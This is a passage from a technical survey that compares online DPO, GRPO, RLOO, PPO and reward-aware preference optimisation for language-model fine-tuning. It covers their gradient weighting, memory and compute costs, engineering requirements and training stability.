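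where $g(y)$ is the gradient of the log-probability of response $y$, and the average runs over all pairs of a correct response $y^+$ and an incorrect response $y^-$. So GRPO compares pairs too, although its formula never mentions them. With four responses the weight is 0.43 if one is correct and 0.5 if two are. It is zero if all four are correct or all four are wrong. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar pairwise form.

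Wu and colleagues tested GRPO with only two responses per prompt. The advantages are then +1 and −1 if exactly one response is correct, and zero otherwise. Averaged over many pairs, these match the advantages that the true value function would give. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a correct response gets +1 only when the other response is wrong, so its average advantage is $1 - p$, which is its reward of 1 minus the true value of the prompt. In their experiments, two-response GRPO kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16 responses and took 21% of the training time.

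*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) proves, however, that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent, using an example of two responses with rewards 1.0 and 0.6. In a group of just these two, their GRPO advantages differ by 2.0. Adding responses with rewards 0.3 and −0.2 to the group shrinks the difference to about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between two responses does not depend on what else the policy generated.

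Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO keeps GRPO's direction while avoiding value estimation and repeated sampling from the current policy. But GRPO has no value function either, and their own method samples four fresh attempts per question. Their theorem is also about individual pairs, and when an update adds up many pairs with different weights, the two methods' totals can point in different directions. In their tests on tool-using agents, DPO on whole attempts did worse than a version of GRPO, scoring 61.6% against 69.6% on Bamboogle, a question-answering benchmark, and 30.0% against 40.0% on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Their full method, which adds comparisons between individual steps, did better than both.

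### What online DPO loses by using only the ranking

Suppose the reward model scores two responses 2.00 and 1.99, so the gap is 0.01 instead of 0.8. RLOO's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.005, but online DPO's first weight stays at 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the higher-scoring response 69% of the time with a gap of 0.8, but only 50.2% of the time with a gap of 0.01. Online DPO therefore weights a pair that is almost a coin toss just as heavily. He et al. make the same criticism of online preference learning in general, which also discards a judge's verdict that two responses are equally good.

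GRPO has the same problem when it uses two responses. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of $r_1 - r_2$, so rewards of 2.00 and 1.99 give advantages of +1 and −1, just as 2.0 and 1.2 do.

Discarding the gap changes what the policy learns, as well as how fast it learns. Let $W(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ outranks another response from the same policy, with ties counting as half. Averaged over all pairs, the first online DPO update is

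$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(2W(y) - 1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first online DPO update is REINFORCE with the win rate in place of the reward. For example, a policy might open an answer either cautiously or boldly. Cautious answers always score 1, while bold ones score 3 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. Maximising reward favours the bold opening. But a bold answer beats a cautious one only 40% of the time, so the update makes bold openings less likely.

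Online DPO therefore does not give an unbiased estimate of the RLHF objective's gradient. RLOO does if its rewards include the KL penalty, as they do in Chittepu and colleagues' version. Its weight is then $\tfrac{1}{2}[(r_1 - r_2) - m]$, which reaches zero when the implicit margin equals the reward gap, as it does under the best policy. Online DPO's weight never reaches zero. For a pair with a reward gap and an implicit margin of 0.8, it is still 0.031, more than half its starting value.

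De Vries and colleagues analyse the same effect for noisy rewards. They find that GRPO's average-based comparison is neutral towards noise, but that DPO's ranking pulls the effective value of a noisy option towards the average of its competitors. They tested this on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. One option had an average reward of 10, and another had an average reward of zero with far more noise. As the noise grew, GRPO still settled on the better option if the learning rate was low enough, while DPO drifted towards choosing at random.

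Ranking has advantages too. In another of their tests, where payoffs were occasionally extreme, GRPO failed to find the best option, while DPO remained stable because an enormous reward counts as just one win. Ranking also makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies RLOO's reward gaps by ten but leaves online DPO's labels unchanged, and a judge that only picks winners doesn't produce scores at all.

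### Ways to use the size of the gap

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which NVIDIA introduced in 2024, puts the size of the gap back into the loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, define it as

$$\mathbb{D}\Big[\,m \;\Big\|\; \eta\,\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ measures the distance between the implicit margin and the reward model's gap, and $\eta$ sets the scale of the gap. DPO makes the margin as large as possible, while RPO tries to make it the right size. $Z(x)$ still cancels, so RPO needs no value function either.

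One choice of $\mathbb{D}$ is half the squared difference. Another is the backward KL distance, which compares the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by the margin and the gap. It gives a weight of $\beta\,[\sigma(\eta(r_1 - r_2)) - \sigma(m)]$. If the gap is infinite, this becomes DPO's weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so DPO is a special case of RPO. Sun and colleagues show that a leave-one-out version of the squared distance, applied to fresh responses with $\eta = 1$, recovers RLOO.

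The table gives the weight on the better response for each method, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the learning rate sets the overall scale.

| Method | Gap 0.8, first step | Gap 0.01, first step | Gap 0.8, margin already 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Online DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| RPO, squared distance | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0 |
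| RPO, backward KL distance | 0.019 | 0.00025 | 0 |

A developer can keep the DPO loss and still get the last row's weights, on average, by drawing each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability. At a score gap of 0.8, the higher-scoring response then wins 69% of the time instead of always. The random draws add noise that RPO avoids.

Sun and colleagues report that online RPO with the backward KL distance outperformed existing algorithms. They treated a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge of quality, so they could cleanly test how well each algorithm optimises a known target. But RPO needs the differences between reward scores to be meaningful, and a policy trained to match those differences also learns the reward model's mistakes about them.

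A simpler remedy is to generate more responses and train on the best and the worst. If rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution, the average gap between two random responses is 1.1 standard deviations. The average gap between the best and worst is 2.1 with four responses and 2.8 with eight, so near-ties become rare. Generating more responses takes more compute, and most of the extra generation is wasted because the loss ignores the responses in the middle.

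Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest does not help when all the responses are about equally good. Truong and colleagues score each of four attempts 1 or 0 for correctness, subtract small penalties for tool calls and length, and pair the highest score with the lowest. If all four attempts are correct, the penalties alone decide the pair. The two scores then differ by less than 0.1, but the plain DPO loss initially gives the pair the same weight as one that matches a correct answer with a wrong one.

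The practical effect of losing this information is uncertain. In He and colleagues' experiments, RLOO, which uses the size of the gap, and online DPO had similar win rates: 80.2% for RLOO and 78.5% for online DPO on TL;DR, 88.3% and 89.8% on helpfulness, and 84.6% and 83.6% on harmlessness. The comparison is imperfect because RLOO learned from an LLM's grades and online DPO from an LLM's direct preferences.

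The paper's own method, direct advantage regression, also needs no value function. It trains on every sampled response, giving more weight to those that score further above the group's average, and reached 98.3% on TL;DR. Fine-tuning on only the best of several responses, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, reached 98.1%, though its summaries were much longer. So the size of the gaps probably doesn't explain most of the improvement over online DPO on that task.

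## What does each extra model cost in memory, compute and engineering work?

A frozen reward model takes about an eighth of the memory and a quarter of the compute of a trained critic the same size. PPO needs both models, while online DPO needs only the reward model. The saving largely disappears if PPO's critic shares the policy's network. Both methods have to generate text during training, which often takes more time than running either model.

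### A memory budget for an 8-billion-parameter policy

A frozen model needs only its weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit formats. A model in training needs far more. With the Adam optimiser and mixed precision, a common set-up, each parameter takes 16 bytes:

- 2 for the weight
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding does not erase small updates
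- 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps for every parameter

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two constants, which give 16 GB for a frozen 8-billion-parameter model and 128 GB for a trained one. The table assumes that every model is the same size as the policy.

| Method | Policy | Reference model | Reward model | Value function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
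| Offline DPO | 128 GB | 16 GB | – | – | 144 GB |
| Online DPO | 128 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | – | 160 GB |
| PPO, separate critic | 128 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | 128 GB | 288 GB |
| PPO, value head | 128 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | under 0.001 GB | 160 GB |

Adding a reward model to offline DPO raises total memory by 11%, while adding a critic to online DPO raises it by 80%. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per trained parameter instead of 16. That raises the first three totals to 160, 176 and 320 GB, but the critic still adds far more memory than the reward model.

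These totals exclude activations, the intermediate results that a network stores during training to compute gradients, and the generation engine, the software that produces responses quickly. A separate engine holds its own copy of the policy's weights, which takes another 16 GB, and a cache that grows with every token. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) puts this cache at 32 KiB per token for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so holding a thousand responses of a thousand tokens each at once would take about 33 GB. Online DPO and PPO both need memory for generation during training, and offline DPO does not. Moving from offline to online DPO therefore adds well over 16 GB, and the reward model may account for the smaller part of it.

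### Measured memory use

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured several methods on Llama 3 8B with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. It did not measure online DPO, but GRPO with a reward model and a reference model keeps the same three networks in memory as online DPO. PPO used 78.96 GB per GPU and GRPO used 64.35 GB. The critic should account for most of the 14.6 GB difference. Every trained model was split evenly across the GPUs, so the budget predicts 128 ÷ 8 = 16 GB per GPU for the critic, close to the measured difference.

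PPO should need 1.8 times as much memory as GRPO according to the budget, but it used only 1.23 times as much. The budget covers 36 GB per GPU for PPO and 20 GB for GRPO, and each method used another 43 or 44 GB for activations, generation and everything else the budget omits. PPO nearly ran out of memory, so it might have used more on GPUs with more available.

At 3 billion parameters, where Huang and colleagues split less of the model state across the GPUs, the difference was 13.2 GB per GPU. The same arithmetic gives nearly 18 GB, so such estimates are only a guide.

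Other measurements confirm that the extra memory goes mainly to training a model rather than storing it. Huang and colleagues' own method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), replaces both the reward model and the critic with one value model, which they train beforehand and freeze. It used 60.49 GB per GPU, slightly less than GRPO. Li and colleagues froze the critic of a 4-billion-parameter policy and saved 9.4 GB per GPU. They had estimated a saving of 7.0 GB, and they attribute the rest to activations that the critic no longer had to store.

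A reward model takes more memory and compute if it has to keep learning during policy training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a version that adds a value head to the reward model and updates it alongside the policy. Peak GPU memory rose from 50 GB to 62 GB, and training time rose from 26 to 29 hours. Both runs kept part of the training state in CPU memory, so the increase in GPU memory understates the total increase in memory.

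### Set-ups that change the budget

*OPPO* (2025), which speeds up PPO by overlapping its stages, uses policies of 3 and 7 billion parameters with value heads. A value head has one weight for each unit of the policy network's width. At a width of 4,096, typical for policies of this size, training the head takes about 65 kilobytes of memory. One of *OPPO*'s set-ups uses seven GPUs for generation and training and an eighth for the reward model. In a system like this, dropping the value function saves almost no memory, while the reward model takes up a whole GPU.

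Adapters shrink the memory gap between a frozen and a trained model. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a network's weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Cooperative Coevolution* estimates that LoRA reduces the memory for its 4-billion-parameter model's weights and training state from 69.4 to 18.6 GiB. Activation memory still grows with context length at about the same rate, because gradients have to pass through the whole network. The policy with its adapter switched off can also serve as the reference model, so the two can share one set of weights. A separate critic with an adapter needs only slightly more memory than a reward model, about 17 GB against 16 GB.

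A large reward model can take more memory than a critic. A frozen reward model with 64 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes as much memory as a trained critic with 8 billion. The table gives the totals for some of these changes, excluding CPU memory and assuming adapters with 1% as many parameters as the policy.

| Set-up | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO, separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
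| Standard budget | 144 GB | 160 GB | 288 GB |
| Adapters on trained models | 17 GB | 33 GB | 51 GB |
| Adam's averages in CPU memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 160 GB |
| 70-billion-parameter reward model | 144 GB | 284 GB | 412 GB |

Moving Adam's averages to CPU memory, known as offloading, saves 64 GB of GPU memory for each trained model, so it helps PPO most. *RAST* (2025) leaves these averages out of its GPU estimates because they can be offloaded. Offloading takes extra time because data has to move between CPU and GPU memory.

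Offline DPO can also do without the reference model during training. Its responses never change, so a developer can compute their reference probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which reduces the total from 144 to 128 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists this among the ways to save GPU memory in DPO. Online DPO can't compute these probabilities before training because the responses don't exist yet.

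How a developer divides the models among GPUs matters just as much. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can split everything evenly, as in Huang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter runs. On eight GPUs, the reward model then takes 2 GB per GPU and the critic 16 GB. Another setting, ZeRO-2, splits only gradients and optimiser state, so every GPU keeps a full copy of the weights. If the frozen models are also copied to every GPU, the reward model takes 16 GB per GPU and the critic 30 GB, or about twice as much instead of eight times. The totals are 46 GB per GPU for offline DPO, 62 GB for online DPO and 92 GB for PPO. Not counting activations, only PPO needs more memory than an 80 GB card has. Huang and colleagues ran out of memory at this model size with ZeRO-1, which splits even less.

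### Compute per response token

A forward pass takes about $2P$ operations per token, where $P$ is the number of parameters, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about $6P$ because the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The compute budget below assumes that all the models are the same size and that each method makes one update per response.

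| Step | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO, separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the response | – | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Compute reference probabilities | $2P$ | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Run the reward model | – | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Estimate values | – | – | $2P$ |
| Train the policy | $6P$ | $6P$ | $6P$ |
| Train the critic | – | – | $6P$ |
| **Total per response token** | $8P$ | $12P$ | $20P$ |
| **Total per prompt, at equal response length** | $16P$ | $24P$ | $20P$ |

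Online DPO uses 40% less compute than PPO per response but 20% more per prompt, because it needs two responses where PPO can use one. If it generates eight responses and trains only on the best and worst, the compute rises to $48P$ per prompt. Generating and scoring all eight takes $32P$, and the reference pass and training on the chosen pair take $16P$. GRPO with eight responses trains on all of them and uses $96P$.

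Each further training pass over the same responses adds $12P$ of compute per token to PPO, which trains two networks, and $6P$ to online DPO. PPO implementations often also recompute the policy's original probabilities before the first update, which adds another $2P$. If PPO uses a value head on the policy instead of a separate value network, the value estimates come from the policy's own passes. PPO then takes about 12 to $14P$ per response token, and much less compute per prompt than online DPO.

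*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses PPO, GRPO and offline DPO more carefully, deriving each method's work (the total number of operations) and depth (the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another). It does not analyse online DPO, but its entries for GRPO with two responses per prompt cover the same steps: generation, one pass each through the reference and reward models, and a policy update. In its formulas, PPO's extra work is a forward pass through the critic to estimate values, then a forward and backward pass to train it. That adds up to $2P + 6P = 8P$, the same difference as in the table.

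Their formulas also include the compute for attention, which grows with the length of the text and which the $2P$ rule leaves out. For a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention adds less than 2% to the compute for a forward pass at 1,000 tokens but doubles it at about 61,000. Attention affects networks of the same shape almost equally, so the ratios between the methods change little.

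Training the reward model takes additional compute, but only once. Huang and colleagues train theirs with two passes over the labelled pairs. Each pair has two responses, so this takes $2 \times 2 \times 6P = 24P$ per pair, as much arithmetic as online DPO needs for one prompt. Training a reward model on 50,000 pairs therefore takes about as much compute as running online DPO on 50,000 prompts with responses of the same length. PPO needs the same reward model, so this is extra compute only in comparison with offline DPO. A developer who reuses a reward model or downloads a public one avoids this training.

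### Why generation often dominates training time

Generation accounts for a sixth of online DPO's arithmetic, but it usually takes a larger share of the time. A policy has to finish one token before it can start the next, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory. An A100 reads about 2 TB per second, so reading the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 8 milliseconds per token, or 8 seconds for a 1,000-token response on one GPU. The arithmetic would take about 0.05 milliseconds per token. When a network evaluates a finished response, it processes all the tokens together and reads the weights far less often.

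When a GPU generates many responses at once, each read of the model's weights serves the whole batch. But the key-value cache limits how many responses fit in memory, and a few long ones can leave the GPU mostly idle after the others have finished. Online DPO's second response need not double the waiting time, since the GPU can generate both responses at once if it has spare capacity.

In Li and colleagues' PPO runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, generation took 181 seconds per step, while a single forward pass through the policy on the finished responses took 43 seconds, even though the two involve roughly the same amount of arithmetic. Generation was still only 31% of the 582-second step, because training the policy took 160 seconds and training the critic took 151.

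Generation's share can be much higher for agents that carry out long tasks. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. Generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours. Besta and colleagues caution that generation is not necessarily the bottleneck, since a well-designed system can score finished responses while still generating longer ones.

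Dropping the critic saves a smaller share of the time than of the computation, because generation takes just as long without a critic. In Li and colleagues' runs, estimating values and training the critic took 189 seconds, or 32% of a step. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a GRPO step took 18% less time than a PPO step at 8 billion parameters and 4% less at 3 billion. GRPO's five responses per prompt complicate that comparison.

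A critic can also save more compute than it uses if it lets the policy learn from fewer responses. With small batches, Wei and colleagues' PPO needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours to reach a result that took GRPO 342. With the largest batches, however, GRPO matched PPO on terminal tasks with 18–29% less compute. Each terminal run used one random seed, and the critics had access to the tests that graded the task, which most critics do not. Wei and colleagues did not test online DPO, so it is uncertain whether the same trade-off applies to it.

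### What developers still have to build

Online DPO removes the work on the value function but keeps nearly everything else that makes PPO harder to run than offline DPO. The table assumes the scorer is a reward model.

| Task | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect preference pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train and validate a reward model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Match chat templates and tokenisers | No | Yes | Yes |
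| Serve the reward model during training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run a fast generation engine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send new weights to the engine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handle unfinished responses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Initialise a value function | No | No | Yes |
| Tune the value loss and its clipping | No | No | Yes |
| Estimate advantages for every token | No | No | Yes |

Chat templates are easy to get wrong. A template uses markers to show where the user's message ends and the answer begins, and these markers differ between model families. If the policy and the reward model come from different families, the training code has to turn each response back into plain text, apply the reward model's template and split the text into that model's tokens. A wrong template may make the scores less accurate without causing an error message. Developers can catch this by checking that the complete scoring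 code still ranks held-out preference pairs correctly.

Serving the reward model is simpler than serving a critic because the reward model is frozen. Besta and colleagues point out that developers can quantize frozen models, copy them, move them to other hardware or run them as independent services. A critic has to be trained alongside the policy, so it belongs inside the training system.

In fully online training, the generation engine needs the policy's new weights after every update. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, that means either moving 16 GB each time or having generation and training share the same GPUs.

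Responses that reach the length limit also need a rule, because a reward model may give an unfinished answer a high score. The usual rule is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score. Suppose an unfinished summary scores 2.0 and a finished one scores 1.2. A penalty of 1.0 lowers the first score to 1.0, so the finished summary is labelled as preferred instead. If both summaries are unfinished, the penalty doesn't change their ranking.

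Online DPO avoids the considerable work of training a value function. A new value function gives poor estimates at first, so developers often train it before using it to guide the policy. Li and colleagues measured the quality of their value function by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. It started at −32 and reached about 0.55 only after 800 training steps. Those steps, which also trained the policy, took 901 GPU-hours. For their terminal agents, Wei and colleagues trained the value function on 16,000 attempts in advance and gave it a learning rate five times the policy's.

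The critic's loss, usually a squared error, also needs tuning, and many implementations clip it to limit how far an estimate can move in one update. Generalised advantage estimation adds the setting $\lambda$, and Wei and colleagues use separate values for the policy and the critic. Online DPO has none of these settings, but it needs two responses that differ enough for the scorer to rank them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes a similar trade-off in GRPO, where developers no longer tune a critic but have to keep the group of responses diverse.

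### Iterative DPO, one phase at a time

Iterative DPO avoids much of the remaining difficulty by running generation, scoring and training one after another. Hu (2024), a developer of the open-source training library OpenRLHF, considers this convenience its main advantage. He describes a typical run as 3 to 10 rounds with 10,000 to 20,000 samples each, compared with 50 to 100 rounds of generation and training for PPO.

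With 8-billion-parameter models, one round could work like this:

1. Load the policy into a generation engine and sample several responses to every prompt. This needs 16 GB for the weights, plus the cache.
2. Unload the policy, load the reward model (16 GB) and score all the responses. Keep the best and the worst for each prompt.
3. Replace the reward model with the reference model (16 GB) and store its log-probability for each response in the pairs.
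4. Unload the reference model and train the policy on the stored pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. This needs 128 GB.

The largest phase needs 128 GB before activations, less than the 144 GB that offline DPO needs with a reference model in memory. Even a 70-billion-parameter reward model would raise that peak only to 140 GB. The models never have to share a GPU, and each phase can use its own software. A developer can also inspect the scores before training on them, or rerun a failed phase without repeating the earlier ones.

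Working in rounds makes the samples stale. If a round contains 10,000 pairs and each update uses 128, the last update trains on responses from a policy that is nearly 80 updates old. PPO could load and unload models in the same way, but would have to do so many more times. Running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs also saves time, but it too makes the samples somewhat stale.

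### Online DPO in TRL

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining, has a fully online DPO trainer, `OnlineDPOTrainer`, which creates the reference model from the policy if the developer doesn't supply one. In the documentation from around version 0.27.0, developers import it from `trl.experimental`. It is therefore not part of the library's stable core, and anyone who depends on it should pin their TRL version.

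A reward model has its own tokeniser, which TRL loads automatically unless the developer chooses another. TRL can also penalise unfinished responses, but this penalty is off by default and works only with reward functions, not judges. Hugging Face set it to 1.0 in its own summarisation runs, where responses were limited to 53 tokens.

The trainer can speed up generation with vLLM, an open-source generation engine. In the default "server" mode, vLLM runs as a separate service, and the trainer sends it new weights through a dedicated network port. In "colocate" mode, vLLM shares the training GPUs and by default may use up to 55% of their memory. That is 44 GB of an 80 GB card, compared with 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Colocation avoids a separate server, but Hugging Face warns that generation and training may compete for resources.

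The other defaults include a $\beta$ of 0.1, a sampling temperature of 0.9, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a limit of 64 new tokens per response, which is too short for most chat tasks. The documentation lists the default maximum length of prompt and response combined as 512 tokens in one place and 256 in another. Developers should set this limit themselves, because the trainer cuts longer texts from the left, which removes the beginning of the prompt.

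The trainer also supports adapters, and its configuration has no critic settings. Hugging Face's introductory example trains a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a small pairwise judge and takes about an hour on eight GPUs. For its 6.9-billion-parameter summarisation run, Hugging Face used one machine with eight H100 GPUs and split gradients and optimiser state among them with ZeRO-2.

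## Is training more stable without a learned value function?

Dropping the value function removes one common cause of failed PPO runs and several settings that a developer would have to tune. Methods without a value function can still collapse, though. Online DPO's best-documented advantage is that it keeps learning from stale samples. This seems to come from the DPO loss, since RLOO has no value function either and does much worse on stale samples.

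Researchers use "stable" in three senses. A run is stable if it does not collapse, with reward or accuracy falling suddenly and staying low. A method is stable if it works across a wide range of settings. A method is also called stable if it still learns from responses generated by an older version of the policy. Training can be stable in one sense but not another. For example, a carefully tuned PPO run may never collapse, even though a slightly different learning rate would have ruined it.

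### How a critic destabilises PPO

PPO calculates advantages from the critic's estimates, so errors in the estimates change what the policy learns. Suppose the expected reward is 0.5 both before and after a certain token, but the critic estimates 0.5 before it and 0.7 after it. With $\lambda = 0$, the token gets an advantage of 0.2, and PPO makes it more probable even though it doesn't raise the expected reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the second estimate drops out and the advantage is the final reward minus 0.5. An error in the first estimate then adds noise but does not favour one token over another. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, later estimates still affect the advantage, so systematic errors in the critic bias the policy's updates.

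Critics are usually least accurate at the start. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, reports an explained variance of −33.6 for a critic that had no training before PPO began. On the usual definition, this means the variance of the critic's errors was about 35 times that of the returns. Explained variance was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), the policy collapsed immediately when training began with a randomly initialised critic.

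A value head can also damage the policy directly. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use search tools, describes how early gradients from an untrained value head corrupt the weights it shares with the policy, so later training has to undo the damage. Without a warm-up for the value head, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark.

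Starting the critic from the reward model avoids random initial estimates, and Lambert describes this as standard since InstructGPT. But it can introduce a systematic error, according to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). A reward model learns to score responses only at their last token, and it tends to give lower scores at earlier positions, where the response is less complete. The critic's estimates for early tokens are therefore too low, which makes those tokens' advantages too high. The policy learns to favour those tokens, and its responses get shorter until it no longer writes out long reasoning.

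Even a well-initialised critic has to track a changing policy, and it learns partly from its own estimates. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has only 0.6% of the weight in the critic's target 100 tokens before the end, and the critic's estimates at later tokens have the rest. VC-PPO, the PPO variant from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, therefore uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. *VAPO* (2025), which builds on VC-PPO for long reasoning, also recommends $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets.

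Some prompts also produce larger critic gradients than others. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt the policy solves half the time, but only 0.14 on one it solves 98% of the time. Even a perfect critic therefore makes much larger errors on the first prompt, and these produce larger gradients because the gradient of a squared loss is proportional to the error. Gonzalez (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found that such high-variance prompts can dominate the critic's updates, and corrected for this by dividing each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns.

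### Settings that control the critic

*OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a training library, lists eleven ways to keep PPO stable. Four of them exist only because PPO has a critic: initialising the critic from the reward model, giving it a higher learning rate than the policy, freezing the policy at first, and using generalised advantage estimation. Two more, normalising rewards and normalising advantages, have no role in online DPO with two responses, because the loss uses only which response scored higher.

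Such details can be small. Detail 24 in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) is reward whitening, in which PPO can rescale the rewards in each mini-batch to a standard deviation of 1 while leaving their mean unchanged. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) instead normalises and clips rewards using their past mean and variance. The table lists the main settings that affect the critic.

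| Setting | Purpose | Documented choice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Avoid random estimates | Copy the reward model (*OpenRLHF*) |
| Warm-up | Improve estimates before the policy uses them | Train until the critic converges on a fixed policy (*VAPO*) |
| Learning rate | Help the critic keep up with the policy | 15 times the policy's (*T1*) |
| $\lambda$ | Limit reliance on the critic's own estimates | 1.0 for the critic, 0.95 for the policy (VC-PPO) |
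| Value clipping | Limit how far estimates move in one update | A threshold of 0.2 (*T1*) |
| Critic mini-batch size | Limit the influence of outliers | Moderately smaller than usual (Gonzalez) |

These choices can make a large difference. In *T1*, the critic's explained variance levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86 after one pass of warm-up over a set of training tasks, and it never became negative. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11 when the critic's learning rate went from 10 to 20 times the policy's. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, assuming no further reward for attempts that training cut short led to faster learning and higher final success than relying on the critic's estimate, even though the assumption is pessimistic.

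With enough care, PPO can run for a long time without collapsing. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports 10,000 stable steps with a recipe that includes critic pretraining and value clipping. Gonzalez's version also stayed stable through full runs on coding, mathematics and search tasks. Its best validation scores were, in relative terms, 14.9%, 2.3% and 9.5% higher than ordinary PPO's.

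The evidence that online DPO is less sensitive to its settings is weaker. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Asynchronous RLHF* that online DPO needed essentially no tuning to do reasonably well on mathematics problems, unlike PPO and RLOO. When they trained a chatbot, the $\beta$ of 0.03 they used for online DPO worked poorly as PPO's KL coefficient. They lowered it to 0.01 for PPO, but the KL divergence still spiked in both PPO runs. They made these observations while developing their experiments, and testing each method over the same range of settings would give stronger evidence. RLOO also needed tuning even though it has no value function, so the value function cannot explain the whole difference.

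### Collapse without a critic

In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained dialogue models with a noisy reward model, and PPO lost far less accuracy than GRPO. Average accuracy fell slightly from the baseline model's 86.3% to 85.2% after PPO, but dropped to 28.8% after GRPO and 56.4% after Dr. GRPO, a modified version. Their own method, which has a more elaborate critic and is unrelated to the decoupled method with the same abbreviation, reached 86.8%.

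But REINFORCE++, which has no critic either, reached 83.9%, so training could withstand the noise without a critic. GRPO did not collapse in a second experiment, where the models trained on science questions. It averaged 35.8% across science and mathematics tests, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 34.6% for the untrained model.

One possible reason for the collapse is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small random differences. Online DPO could have a similar problem because it gives a near-tie as much weight as a clear win. Zhu and colleagues did not test Online DPO, so their results cannot show whether it would have collapsed.

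### Warning signs in online DPO

Online DPO has failures of its own, most of which develop gradually. The table lists what to plot and what to try first.

| Warning sign | What to plot | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses lose probability | Log-probability per token on a fixed set of good responses | Add a next-token loss on chosen responses, or lower the learning rate |
| Responses grow longer | Average length and the share that reach the limit | Penalise length and unfinished responses, or pair responses of similar length |
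| Entropy shrinks | Entropy per token and the share of nearly identical pairs | Raise the sampling temperature, or generate more responses per prompt |
| The policy drifts from the reference model | Estimated KL divergence | Raise $\beta$, lower the learning rate, or stop earlier |

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, so it can fall even while both responses lose probability. For example, log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same loss as 2 and −3. Online DPO partly guards against this because if probability shifts to some other kind of text, the policy soon generates that text, and the scorer can rank it.

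Fresh samples also change how to read the logs. A policy's KL divergence from the reference model cannot be negative, and the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses estimates it. With two fresh responses per prompt, the chosen and rejected implicit rewards therefore cannot both stay below zero on average. If they do, the samples may be stale, or the trainer's probabilities may differ from the generation engine's, for example because the sampling temperature was not 1.

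Falling raw log-probabilities, however, may only mean that responses are getting longer. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 200-token response has a log-probability of −100 and a 290-token response has one of −145. This is why the recommendation in the table is to use a fixed set of responses and average per token. If good responses keep losing probability while the scorer's ratings stop improving, the policy is probably moving towards worse text. A next-token loss on the chosen response counters this by directly training the policy to give that response a higher probability.

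In Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbot runs, average response length rose from 198 tokens before training to 286 after online DPO, a 44% increase. With PPO, it rose only 11%, to 220. Both runs penalised unfinished responses heavily, so that penalty alone does not keep finished answers short.

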